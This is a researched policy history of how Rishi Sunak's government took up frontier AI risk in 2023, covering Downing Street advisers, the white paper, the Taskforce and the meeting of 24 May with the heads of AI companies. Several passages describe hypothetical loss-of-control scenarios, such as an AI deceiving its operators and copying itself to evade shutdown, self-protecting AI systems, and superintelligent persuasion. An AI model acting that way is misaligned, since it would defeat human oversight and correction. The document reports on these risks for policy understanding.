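# How Downing Street took up frontier AI risk in 2023: the UK Taskforce, the AI Safety Institute and the Bletchley Park summit

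## What a British prime minister can do about AI without Parliament

Rishi Sunak, the UK's Conservative prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, made the safety of advanced artificial intelligence a personal priority in 2023. On 24 May he met the heads of leading AI companies in Downing Street. By 2 November, less than six months later, he had hosted an international summit on the subject at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, and launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models for dangerous abilities. By early December 2026, Parliament had still passed no Act aimed at the companies that build the most advanced systems, although two Labour prime ministers, Keir Starmer and then Andy Burnham, had succeeded Sunak.

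Politics explains part of that gap, and the British constitution explains another part. A prime minister can reorganise the government almost at will, but has very little power over anyone outside government without Parliament.

### Number 10 and the offices around it

Number 10, the prime minister's office in Downing Street, has a private office of career civil servants, a policy unit, communications staff and several dozen political appointees. Its structure and culture change with each prime minister, according to *Working with Number 10* (2023), a guide for ministers from the Institute for Government, a think tank. Formal rank matters less there than access to the prime minister. The authority of the head of the policy unit, for example, depends entirely on the prime minister's confidence (Haddon, *Becoming Prime Minister*, 2019). Gavin Barwell, Theresa May's former chief of staff, told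 the Institute for Government that part of his job was to sit outside the prime minister's room and control who got in.

The political appointees are special advisers. They are temporary civil servants, but are exempt from the duty of impartiality that binds permanent officials. Ministers seldom advertise the posts, and the prime minister approves every appointment and employs the most advisers. Sunak had 45 in March 2024, according to the Institute for Government's *Special advisers*. An adviser may pass on a minister's instructions and comment on the advice that officials draft, but may not authorise public spending or manage civil servants, under the rules set out in the Institute for Government's *Special advisers’ code of conduct*. An adviser also may not use a minister's statutory powers. An adviser's influence comes from the minister, and it ends when the minister leaves or loses trust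 in the adviser.

People in Westminster have long argued about whether this arrangement is a good one. The official defence, in the Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Special Advisers* (2024), is that a separate channel for political advice helps permanent officials stay neutral. Lord O'Neill, a former Treasury minister, complained to the Institute for Government about young advisers who answer only to their minister and pursue ideas "without always road-testing things in the real world".

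The Cabinet Office is connected to Number 10 by an internal door. Its main job is to run the cabinet and its committees, where ministers settle disputes between departments and take decisions that bind them all. It also houses teams working on a prime minister's own priorities. Tony Blair put a Social Exclusion Unit there, and May a Race Disparity Unit. Most policy work happens in the departments, according to the Institute for Government's *Cabinet Office*. Each department has a secretary of state at its head, a budget, and the staff to carry out what ministers announce. In 2023 the department for AI was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created that February. The Institute for Government later called it a rare example of a well-planned reorganisation.

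### What a prime minister can order

Sunak needed no Act of Parliament to create DSIT. In *Central intelligence*, a column hostile to the practice, Talbot wrote that prime ministers make, merge and destroy departments at whim by using the royal prerogative, the powers that once belonged to the monarch and that ministers now exercise. Many other countries would require legislation. In *Making and breaking Whitehall departments*, White and Dunleavy (2010) found only one new prime minister since 1950 who had left the structure of departments alone. They thought the power worth keeping, though a blunt instrument.

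A prime minister can easily reorganise departments because Acts usually give powers to a secretary of state rather than a named department, and one secretary of state can stand in for another. The House of Commons Public Administration Select Committee's *Eighth Report* of the 2007–08 session proposed giving Parliament a debate and a vote on major reorganisations, but did not ask for an Act each time. The practice continued in July 2026, when Burnham abolished DSIT, shared out its work and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. He also set up a new AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 Taskforce. *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (Markson, 2026) reported that a minister told Parliament about the changes in a written statement.

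The Institute for Government estimated that a new department costs at least £15 million in direct spending, and up to £34 million more in work lost while staff adjust. A smaller step is to set up a unit inside an existing department. Haddon cites the Rough Sleeping Unit of the early 2000s and David Cameron's Troubled Families unit, and notes that prime ministers often place such teams in the department already responsible for the subject. The department can then handle the payroll and contracts while the prime minister keeps a personal interest in the results.

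A prime minister has less freedom with money than with people, because Parliament votes the spending totals each year and the Treasury enforces them. Within those totals, ministers can move funds to a new priority, and a science department can already pay for work such as AI research or the testing of AI models.

A prime minister needs no legislation to invite foreign leaders and company heads to a meeting, ask them for promises and publish a joint declaration. But guests may decline, or promise and not deliver. AISI began with the same limit. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), said that it was "not a regulator", that it would exchange information voluntarily and that it would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

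### What needs an Act

In the Case of Proclamations of 1610, English judges held that the king could not create a new offence by announcing it. The same rule applies to ministers. A government needs an Act of Parliament to make a company hand over a model for testing, to fine it for refusing, or to create a regulator that can do either. Ministers can make detailed regulations only where an earlier Act has given them the power. Existing regulators can also apply current law. The Information Commissioner, for example, can act against an AI company that mishandles personal data, but has no general remit over whether its model could help somebody build a weapon.

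The UK government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), the manual for officials who prepare bills, describes a long road.

| Step | What it demands | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Usually a green paper (for discussion), a white paper (detailed proposals) and public consultation | The lead department's ministers |
| Bid for a slot | A case that the bill is both important and nearly ready | The Parliamentary Business and Legislation Committee, then the cabinet |
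| Collective agreement | Settled policy, with costs cleared in advance | The relevant cabinet committee and the Treasury |
| Drafting | Legal instructions, explanatory notes, a human rights analysis and, for rules on business, an impact assessment | The business committee approves the final text |
| King's Speech | A place in the list of bills that opens each session of Parliament | The cabinet |
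| First House | First reading, second reading, committee, report, third reading | The House of Commons or the House of Lords |
| Second House | Broadly the same five stages | The other House |
| Royal Assent | One text that both Houses accept | The monarch, as a formality |

Parliamentary time is scarce. A session usually lasts about a year, and departments bid for about twice as many bills as it can hold. Government bills get at most about a third of the time in the Commons chamber. The customary intervals between a bill's stages add up to roughly two months, not counting days of debate, and preparing the bill normally takes much longer. A bill fails if Parliament has not finished with it before a general election.

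The queue also explains why ministers say they will legislate "when parliamentary time allows". They are not supposed to promise a bill for the coming session until the business committee has agreed to it. Until then they may use only that phrase, and only after colleagues have agreed the policy. The wording of a government announcement on AI therefore shows roughly how far a bill has got. A bill in the King's Speech has a slot. A bill promised for when time allows does not have one yet, and a plan to consult may not have an agreed policy behind it.

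A determined prime minister can overcome these obstacles. The UK government tells officials that the legislative programme should reflect its overall priorities, so a bill the prime minister wants has a strong claim to a slot, and Parliament has a fast-track procedure for emergencies. But passing an Act takes sustained commitment from the prime minister and goodwill from other ministers, and setting up a unit takes much less of both.

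### Frontier AI and three groups of risk

Any such Act would have to say which systems it covered. In 2023 the government settled on the term frontier AI. That October the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, used the official definition, which covers highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. At the time these were mostly very large neural networks like those behind ChatGPT, programs that learn patterns from enormous quantities of text and other data, and only a handful of companies could build them.

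The definition is relative, so the models it covers change over time. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in mid-2023, was frontier AI then but no longer is. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, objected in July 2023 that "frontier model" was a moving target that left existing models out of regulation (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*). His objection fits the AI companies' definition better than the government's. That month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had defined frontier models as ones that *exceed* the best existing systems, which would exempt everything already on sale. The government's definition added "match", so it included the best products on the market, but it still gave drafters no fixed line to put in a statute.

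In an October 2023 discussion paper, Department for Science, Innovation and Technology officials grouped the dangers under discussion into misuse, social harms and loss of control. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a capable model to do harm, for instance by getting its help to develop a chemical weapon. Social harms can occur without anyone intending them, as when a chatbot gives many people skewed or biased advice. Loss of control means that human overseers can no longer restrain a system. For example, it might deceive its operators and copy itself to other computers before they could shut it down.

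The evidence for the three risks differed in kind. In AISI's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cited chatbots that had already encouraged harmful acts, but it attributed the fear of losing control to "some experts". The reviewers of the UK government's discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, had quite different outlooks. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field who had come to fear catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising inflated claims about AI. They only commented on drafts, and the paper carries a notice that it represents neither their views nor official policy. For the Bletchley Park summit, ministers narrowed the list to two risks. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, from September 2023, names misuse and loss of control as the summit's focus.

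Existential risk, a phrase common in the debates of 2023, means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It is narrower than any of these groups. Misuse or loss of control might lead to such an outcome, though most instances of either would not.

### Kingdon's account of agenda-setting

Governments know of far more problems than they can attend to. Political scientists use the term "agenda-setting" for the process by which a few of these problems get serious attention. The best-known account of it is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), for which the American scholar John Kingdon studied health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon built on the earlier "garbage can" model of organisations, in which people with little time and unclear aims often start with a solution and look for a problem to attach it to, rather than working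 neatly from problem to solution.

Kingdon described three largely separate streams. In the problem stream, attention jumps from one issue to another, sometimes because of a dramatic event, as when a rail crash makes signalling urgent for a few weeks. The policy stream holds proposals that specialists in and around government have been working on, which develop slowly as people revise them and get used to them. The politics stream consists of what makes leaders willing to act, such as their own beliefs, the public mood, pressure from parties and interest groups, or a change of government. Major change requires all three to meet during a brief "window of opportunity", according to the summary of Kingdon's argument in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016).

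Somebody usually has to bring them together. Kingdon called such a person a policy entrepreneur, which *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, defines as someone who invests considerable time, energy and resources in changing the agenda. The entrepreneur shows busy leaders that a favoured solution answers the problem now worrying them. Kingdon thought their power was limited. He compared them to surfers, who can be ready for a big wave and ride it well but cannot make it.

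One weakness of the theory is that Kingdon devised it to explain how an issue gets on to the agenda. Other scholars later extended it to what governments then decide, but an issue can reach the top of a leader's list and never become law. The theory is also so easy to apply that a researcher can read a couple of chapters and produce a publishable case. Cairney and Jones examined 41 studies that a leading expert had picked as good examples, and judged that few of them engaged seriously with wider theory. With hindsight, almost any policy that succeeded looks like three streams meeting, so the theory is useful only if one can say what a missing stream would have looked like.

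Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two other American political scientists, offered a rival account called punctuated equilibrium, in which sudden bursts of change interrupt long periods of stability. The two accounts differ over how much preparation sudden change needs. If Kingdon is right, a sudden decision should draw on a proposal that specialists had been refining for years. Baumgartner and Jones would expect radical change to need less of this groundwork when an issue moves to a part of government with little stake in the existing policy.

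## Advisers and early warnings in government, 2020 to early 2023

Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to Boris Johnson (prime minister from 2019 to 2022), took an interest in AI earlier than most people in Westminster. *The silent coup*, an investigation for the New Statesman magazine (Dunn, 2026), reports that on his first day in Number 10, in July 2019, he wore a T-shirt with the logo of OpenAI, then a largely unknown company. He had already written about the dangers of AI in a blog post, *On the referendum #31*, whose title includes "nuclear/AGI safety". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.) The post is mainly about how governments buy and manage technology, but it opens with a warning from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that rational systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and copy themselves unless somebody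 designed them not to.

That was also the subject of the job advert that Cummings posted on his blog on the first working day of 2020. The 3,000-word advert invited applications from data scientists, software developers, economists, project managers and, most famously, "weirdos and misfits with odd skills". Civil Service World's *Cummings seeks "weirdos and misfits" to work in No.10* reported his complaints that he had to make decisions well outside his competence and that the civil service moved people between unrelated jobs before they had mastered any of them. Garry Graham of Prospect, a union for public servants, said the advert read like recruitment for "an insurgency or sect" and that government also needed rigour and stability.

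### A data team inside Number 10

One result was a data science team called 10DS, formed in mid-2020. Laura Gilbert, who had a doctorate in particle physics and had been technology chief of a medical start-up, saw the director's job advertised online and applied, she told the technology news site DIGIT, "with absolutely no expectations whatsoever". She started in September 2020 and stayed until January 2025, according to LSE's *Dr Laura Gilbert*. The team therefore outlasted Cummings, who left Number 10 in November 2020, by more than four years.

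10DS had little to do with the dangers of AI. Its official remit, set out in its own *10 Data Science*, was to improve the data and evidence behind important decisions and to challenge other parts of government on theirs. Even so, it changed who could speak to a prime minister with authority. A former senior civil servant told Dunn that officials had once held a "monopoly on advice". With its own analysts, Number 10 could now check a department's claims, and the prime minister might see data that contradicted the department's most senior official.

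Lloyd, at the Institute for Government, was sceptical of the plan. In *A No10 data science unit could create more problems than it solves*, he pointed out that much government data was of poor quality or stuck in old computer systems, which a small team in Downing Street could not fix. He also thought departments would become defensive if outsiders challenged them, and he noticed that the information pack for applicants left out ethics. His most lasting complaint was that 10DS would add one more public body to the many with overlapping responsibilities for data, a problem officials also had with AI in 2023.

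### James Phillips and the researchers

James Phillips, a neuroscientist and one of Cummings's recruits, entered Downing Street on 15 April 2020, during the first Covid lockdown, as a special adviser on science and technology in the policy unit. He had finished his doctorate only months earlier, and knew Cummings a little through a network of people interested in how the best research laboratories of the past had worked. In *How to Build the British ARPA*, a Statecraft interview about his time in government, he said he had been given no specific brief and a lot of freedom to look for things others had missed.

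His first big fight was over Covid testing, and it shaped his view of officials. British rules then required tests to be at least as sensitive as laboratory PCR tests. Phillips's group argued in April that fast, cheap tests for everybody would control the virus better, even if each test missed more cases. By his account, the officials in charge could not follow the argument, so they compared it with the advice of international bodies and assumed that the newcomers were cranks. The policy changed only in July, after he wrote a 20-page paper and Cummings called a meeting with the government's chief scientific adviser. This account is Phillips's own, and it flatters him. He concluded that a government trying something unusual should hire a separate team that believes in the idea, a lesson that recurs in the AI story.

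He tried to apply that lesson in setting up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a funder of high-risk science that the Conservatives had promised in their 2019 manifesto. Its designers chose the leaders first and let them work out the programmes, free of most of the usual procurement rules. Matt Clifford, who later helped Sunak with AI, became its chair.

Phillips's team also talked often to AI researchers. In *Mind games*, an article for the Spectator, Phillips (2023) recalled that researchers at technology companies thought they were much closer to superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence, than anyone was saying in public. Some were frightened, he wrote. Their systems were doing things they could neither predict nor understand, and they did not know how to control those systems.

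Phillips published this in October 2023, days before the Bletchley Park summit, without naming the researchers or giving dates. It is good evidence that people in Number 10 heard such warnings before ChatGPT made AI famous, but weak evidence of how seriously anyone above him took them. The only early warning with a date is from 2021, when, Dunn reports, Phillips told a group of MPs that somebody else's politics could be built into AI models, and was asked, "What's AI?" That warning was about political influence rather than catastrophe.

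Some people in Britain had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since about 2012, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. But discussion of regulation was about bias and discrimination. By 2022 ministers had settled on a "pro-innovation" strategy, under which existing regulators would supervise the uses of AI with a light touch and nobody would regulate the underlying technology. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics from outside government, had already recommended against a dedicated AI regulator in 2020.

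### What Phillips asked for

Phillips left government in 2022 and made his detailed public proposals on AI the following year. In June 2023 he and three co-authors published *A New National Purpose*, a report for Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader. It called for a national laboratory named Sentinel (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023). A post about the report on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, explained that nobody yet knew how to control advanced AI, so a regulator would need to work alongside researchers studying the problem. Sentinel would research and test safe AI, and would in time become the "brain" of both a British and an international regulator.

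He went further in the Spectator that October. He wanted:

- an audit of the risks before companies released the next generation of models, and an independent body to appraise them;
- an international laboratory, so that no single company controlled the most advanced work;
- a cap on the computing power used to train models;
- physical security around advanced systems, including "kill switches".

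He was particularly critical of "evals", the tests that companies ran on their own models with partners they chose. He argued that evals did nothing to slow the race between laboratories, because companies ran them only once a model existed, and that companies that wrote the tests would in effect write the rules. A compulsory audit or a cap on computing power would need an Act of Parliament, and Phillips himself complained that regulation depended on the companies' goodwill.

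These proposals show the views that one of the few technically trained people in Johnson's Number 10 came to hold. They appeared after ministers had announced the Taskforce in April 2023, so they cannot show what he was asking for inside government in 2021.

### A state laboratory, for other reasons

A public AI laboratory had already been proposed before April 2023, for a different reason. On 22 February, *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), the first report in the series, recommended that Britain develop its own general-purpose AI systems. The government would begin by buying them from a group of British firms. At the same time it would start "an elite public-sector research effort" modelled on OpenAI and DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. Blair and Hague thought policy might have only a few months left to help Britain catch up.

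Blair and Hague worried mainly about Britain's decline and its dependence on foreign technology. They argued that general-purpose AI would soon be used throughout the economy, so relying entirely on foreign suppliers would put national security and competitiveness at risk. Britain had only 1.3 per cent of the combined computing power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, less than Finland or Italy. Researchers were leaving universities for American companies that paid better and had far more computing power. Blair and Hague also mentioned that deep learning, the method behind current AI, produced "alien forms of intelligence" that nobody fully understood, and that the state lacked the expertise to oversee it. But they wanted the laboratory chiefly so that Britain could build the technology and use it in public services.

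Four months later the same institute was proposing a laboratory to make AI safe. In Kingdon's terms, its staff already had a solution and attached it to a new problem. The solution did not fit perfectly, because building a British rival to ChatGPT and testing other people's models are different jobs that need different amounts of money. But both need highly paid specialists, large computers and freedom from ordinary civil service rules.

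Blair and Hague criticised those rules, citing six-month recruitment processes and pay controls that put off world-class engineers. They said the Vaccine Taskforce, the greatest success of Britain's response to Covid, had worked because ministers exempted it from normal procedures. They also wanted a science and technology unit spanning Number 10 and the Cabinet Office, with experts who advised the prime minister directly and could clear obstacles in departments. They wrote that an attempt to create one in 2021 appeared to have stalled.

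### Many units and no owner

Technical knowledge was scarce even at the centre of government. Phillips told Dunn he had once imagined that government had a "deep competence" behind the political circus, but found that the experts were outnumbered and that there was often no familiarity with science and technology at all.

Sunak's new department, DSIT, was supposed to help, but some who worked there recall that it was poorly equipped at first. One unnamed source told Dunn that for months many of its civil servants had "no office, no email addresses, no kit". A former adviser said that staff could not use the new AI tools they were meant to be making policy on. According to Dunn, senior officials feared that Downing Street might see embarrassing questions put to an internal chatbot, because the department shared a server with the Cabinet Office. A Cabinet Office source replied that nobody there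 could see the department's data or would have been interested in it. Others complained that senior officials left technical questions to universities, and that the advisory bodies were full of professors and vice-chancellors rather than people who worked in technology companies.

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, several groups competed to take charge of AI. A person who worked in Number 10 at the time described to Dunn a "tense" contest for money, staff and power. None of the bodies below could tell another department what to do about AI.

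| Body | Its claim on AI |
|---|---|
| DSIT | The department responsible for science and technology from February 2023 |
| Office for AI | The policy team for AI, by then part of DSIT |
| Government Digital Service | Built and ran the government's online services |
| Central Digital and Data Office | Set digital and data policy across departments |
| AI Council | A panel of outside advisers |
| Incubator for AI | Gilbert's second team, set up later in 2023 to build AI tools for public services |

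DSIT also had a minister for AI, Viscount Camrose. Staff at the Government Digital Service compared this to having a minister for email, while DSIT officials thought the digital service was "asleep at the wheel".

Most of these quotations come from unnamed people talking about their rivals, and at least one is unfair. A source told Dunn that the Office for AI "published nothing in 2023", but Blair and Hague described it that February as developing the white paper on AI regulation, which came out in March. There is better evidence for the general picture of confusion. The Committee on Standards in Public Life found in 2020 that the government had three separate sets of ethical principles for using AI, with no clear account of how they fitted together. Its chair, Lord Evans, was still following up the committee's 2020 recommendations in July 2023, when he wrote to both Camrose and Henry de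 Zoete, who by then had the job of coordinating AI strategy across government.

### Henry de Zoete's route into Number 10

De Zoete, who later advised Sunak, had worked closely with Cummings in two earlier jobs, according to Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. He was a special adviser at the Department for Education under Michael Gove from 2010 to 2013, and then digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. He also had a technology start-up, which Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* dates to 2014 and describes as backed by Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley investor in young companies.

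This is probably what Dunn means by writing that de Zoete had "worked in Silicon Valley with Sam Altman", the head of OpenAI. Altman ran Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019, and de Zoete sold his company in 2019. De Zoete's official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, includes no job at OpenAI or at Y Combinator itself. Altman probably knew him as a founder whose company he had backed, which is a weaker tie than a colleague's but enough for one to contact the other.

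Sources differ on when de Zoete joined the government. Dunn says he came to Downing Street in 2022. The official biography lists him as the prime minister's AI adviser from 2023 to 2024 and a non-executive member of the Cabinet Office board from 2020 to 2024. In the letter of 11 July, Evans (2023) congratulated him on his "recent appointment" as adviser on AI to the prime minister and deputy prime minister, so the formal post began around the middle of 2023.

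The board seat may explain the earlier date. Non-executive members are outsiders who give a department "independent advice, support and scrutiny", in the words of the government notice *Cabinet Office Non Executive Directors Announced*. De Zoete did not run AI policy, but from 2020 he had good reason to be in the building next door to Number 10 and to know its senior officials. He could have begun helping on AI informally in 2022. Alternatively, Dunn may have the date wrong by a year.

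When he did get the AI job, it was as a civil servant rather than a special adviser, Trendall reports. He had worked in Gove's office and for Vote Leave, but the post formally required him to be impartial. That may also have made it easier for a Labour government to bring him back in 2026.

### The warnings from the companies and from Hinton

According to Dunn, de Zoete was excited by AI but worried about its power. When he arrived in Number 10, he went to see Simon Case, the cabinet secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant. He told Case that executives from the rival AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic had recently gone to the White House to warn that they did not fully understand what their own models were doing or what risks the models might pose. De Zoete then arranged for the British government to have the same briefing.

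Dunn gives no source for this conversation. Case spoke to him on the record about a later cabinet meeting, so he may be the source here too. Dunn's date may also be too early. The best-known visit of this kind took place on 4 May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft met Vice-President Kamala Harris at the White House. If de Zoete meant that visit, he spoke to Case in May 2023, and the briefing he arranged was probably Sunak's meeting with company heads on 24 May. If company staff had gone to Washington privately some months before, Dunn's date could be right.

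The order of events matters for judging the advisers' influence. If de Zoete had brought the warning to Case in 2022, he would have been ahead of public alarm about AI. By May 2023 newspapers were covering the subject widely, and he would have been helping people get access to Sunak, who had several other reasons to meet them. Kingdon's comparison of policy entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a wave fits the second case but somewhat understates de Zoete's influence in the first.

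Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, also came to Downing Street. Dunn places his meeting with Alex Burghart, then a Cabinet Office minister, shortly after ChatGPT's release. This date may also be imprecise, since Hinton made his fears widely known only when he left Google in May 2023. According to one unnamed person in the room, Hinton told Burghart that superintelligence carried huge risks and that his most pressing worry was persuasion. He said that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the US Capitol in January 2021 "just from tweeting", and that nobody thought Trump was superintelligent. He asked what a superintelligence on Twitter could get people to do.

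A former official told Dunn that the government had until then been worrying about a "Terminator 2 scenario", with chatbots going out of control and launching nuclear weapons. Hinton also took that possibility seriously, but his argument about persuasion was closer to what Phillips had told MPs in 2021. Ministers later chose two risks for the summit, misuse and loss of control, and neither was specifically about political persuasion.

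Dunn writes that Altman met Sunak in early 2023 and played him a convincing deepfake, an AI-made imitation, of his own voice. Dunn gives no source for the story, named or anonymous. The government's notice *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together on 24 May, which is late for "early 2023". Altman may have met Sunak alone before that, or he may have played the deepfake at the May meeting.

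When asked in 2026 what had inspired the summit, Sunak talked about the joint meeting and did not mention a recording. In *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of the podcast Tools and Weapons, he said the three men had told him that their technology was improving faster than even they had expected, and that political leaders would have to deal with its risks during their time in office. By then he was an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic, and he was speaking to Microsoft's president. He also said he had been thinking about AI since working in California, well before he became prime minister.

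## How Sunak took up the risk of advanced AI, March to June 2023

When Sunak met the three company heads on 24 May 2023, his government's AI policy was eight weeks old, and ministers had written it mainly to help businesses use the technology. Less than three weeks after the meeting, he told an audience of founders and investors that Britain had to lead on AI safety as well. Public documents establish most of the dates in between, but accounts of the meeting itself conflict.

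### The March white paper

On 29 March Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state at DSIT, presented the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament. In this white paper ministers asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI, each in its own field:

- safety, security and robustness;
- appropriate transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
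- contestability and redress, which means that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

Regulators would get guidance but no new powers. The equality and data protection regulators, for instance, might issue joint advice on software that shortlists job applicants. The government would set up a central team to look for risks that fell outside existing regulators' remits, but it would not create a new AI regulator. Donelan wrote in her foreword that the government did not intend to legislate at first, because rushing to do so might put undue burdens on business.

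Ministers expected to legislate later, "when parliamentary time allows", to require regulators to have due regard to the principles. As that phrase implies, no parliamentary time had been set aside for the bill. Ministers also kept the option of dropping it if the voluntary system worked, although some regulators had warned that they lacked the legal basis to apply the principles. Even if passed, the bill would have bound regulators, not the companies that build AI.

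The white paper kept to the 2022 strategy of regulating uses of AI rather than the technology. Donelan's example was a chatbot, which carries very different risks when it summarises a long article and when it gives medical advice. This approach works well for a hospital or a bank, which already has a regulator, but badly for a model whose dangerous abilities exist before anyone has put it to a particular use. Ministers partly admitted this difficulty when they wrote that researchers had not agreed on how foundation models work, what risks they pose or even what they can do. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model, trained on vast amounts of data, that people can adapt to many tasks.) But the government thought it too soon to decide who should be liable for these models, and feared that putting too much responsibility on their makers would hamper innovation.

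In a box about the central team's work, officials wrote in the white paper that the team would monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from AGI and AI's effect on biosecurity. They also warned there that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk. Elsewhere in the white paper, they illustrated more ordinary harms, such as fake pornography of a real person, biased credit scoring and phishing emails. In March, the government treated the possibility that AI might threaten humanity's survival as one unlikely risk to include in a future risk register.

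### Hogarth's essay and the first £100 million

Two weeks later, on 13 April, the Financial Times published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay by Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor with stakes in dozens of AI companies. Hogarth used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent system that could improve without human help and reshape the world. He argued that a few companies were racing to build one with hardly any oversight, and that far too few researchers were working on how to keep it under control. He proposed confining the most advanced work to a highly secure, government-controlled facility, which he called "the Island", and outlawing it everywhere else. He thought it might take a catastrophe to make governments act.

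The Island would have needed legislation in several countries, and the white paper contained no comparable proposal. It is unclear whether Sunak read the essay that spring, but he put Hogarth in charge of the Taskforce nine weeks after it appeared, so its argument did not disqualify Hogarth.

The cabinet discussed AI in the week after the essay. Ministers agreed that AI could transform the country, that it needed public confidence, and that regulation should keep people safe without preventing innovation, according to the UK government's press release of 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. In the same release, Sunak and Donelan announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The government had first mentioned the idea in March in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its foreign and security strategy. The Taskforce would follow the model of the Covid Vaccine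 Taskforce, which Blair and Hague had praised in February, and would report directly to Sunak and Donelan. Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, would advise on it until ministers found a chair.

The money was for computing infrastructure and buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Officials wrote of "sovereign", or home-grown, capability and cited research suggesting that wide adoption of AI could triple the country's productivity growth rate. All of this was close to what Blair and Hague had asked for.

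The April announcement also covered safety, but mostly as a condition for selling and using AI. Donelan promised that the Taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability so that the public and businesses would trust AI enough to adopt it. The UK government also wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety". Sunak's own remarks were about growth, better-paid jobs, healthcare and security. He mentioned "safe and trustworthy AI" once and said nothing about catastrophe.

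### Guardrails in May

AI risk became much harder to ignore in early May, when Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers and the White House called in the heads of four companies. Sunak's tone changed too. On 18 May, the day before the G7 summit opened in Hiroshima, he said that Britain would introduce "guardrails" and that its regulation must evolve alongside the technology, according to LBC's *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023). The threats under discussion were job losses and disinformation. BT, the telecoms company, had just announced that it would cut up to 55,000 jobs by the end of the decade, partly because of AI.

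Sunak did not specify what he meant by "guardrails", which could mean anything from a code of conduct to an Act of Parliament. The date of the remark matters more than the wording, because it shows that he was talking publicly about limits on AI, though not yet about extinction, six days before the company heads came to Downing Street and before the G7 leaders had discussed it.

### Three accounts of the meeting on 24 May

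Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met Sunak in the cabinet room. Chloe Smith, who was running DSIT while Donelan was on maternity leave, joined them. That day Number 10 published a joint statement in which Sunak and the three men said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". This appears to be the first public statement in which Number 10 acknowledged that AI might pose an existential threat, though only by listing such threats among the risks discussed.

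The rest of *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* stays close to the March policy. Sunak defended the white paper as deliberately agile, and the safety measures discussed were "voluntary actions" that the companies were considering. But while the company heads agreed to work closely with the Taskforce on better public services, already part of its job in April, the Taskforce would now also develop approaches to AI safety that could inform other countries.

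Two later accounts add detail. One is in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), an article about AISI that Billy Perrigo based partly on unnamed sources. The other is Sunak's own, in the 2026 podcast in which he recalled the company heads' warning.

| Question | *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, May 2023 | TIME, January 2025 | Sunak on Tools and Weapons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
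| Who raised the risks? | Unclear | Sunak, to his visitors' surprise, after polite talk about the economy | The company heads, who had come to warn him |
| Did they discuss the extinction statement? | No mention | Yes: Sunak asked why the three had signed it | No mention |
| Where did the summit come from? | No mention | Sunak invited them to one that Britain was planning | Sunak proposed it to his staff the next day |
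| What did the companies promise? | To work closely with the Taskforce | To let the government test models before release | Sunak dates the promise on testing to Bletchley Park |

There is reason to doubt the dramatic moment in both later accounts. Three rival companies and a prime minister's office do not usually produce a joint statement on the day of a meeting unless their staff have agreed most of it beforehand. De Zoete had also probably helped to arrange the discussion, after telling Simon Case about similar warnings in Washington. So it is hard to believe that the visitors were surprised to hear Sunak mention risk, or that Sunak had no idea what they had come to say. Most likely both sides arrived planning to discuss it, and each later remembered its own part as decisive.

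Sunak's memory of the details is also imprecise. On Tools and Weapons he placed these events in "early '23", and thought the only other time the three men had appeared together was at a hearing in Congress. Altman had testified to a Senate committee on 16 May, but without Hassabis or Amodei. This doesn't show that Sunak was wrong about the larger point. He recalled that he "went away that night and reflected", and told his team the next morning that AI needed its own gathering of world leaders, and that the companies should attend because, unlike the makers of the first nuclear weapons, they were private.

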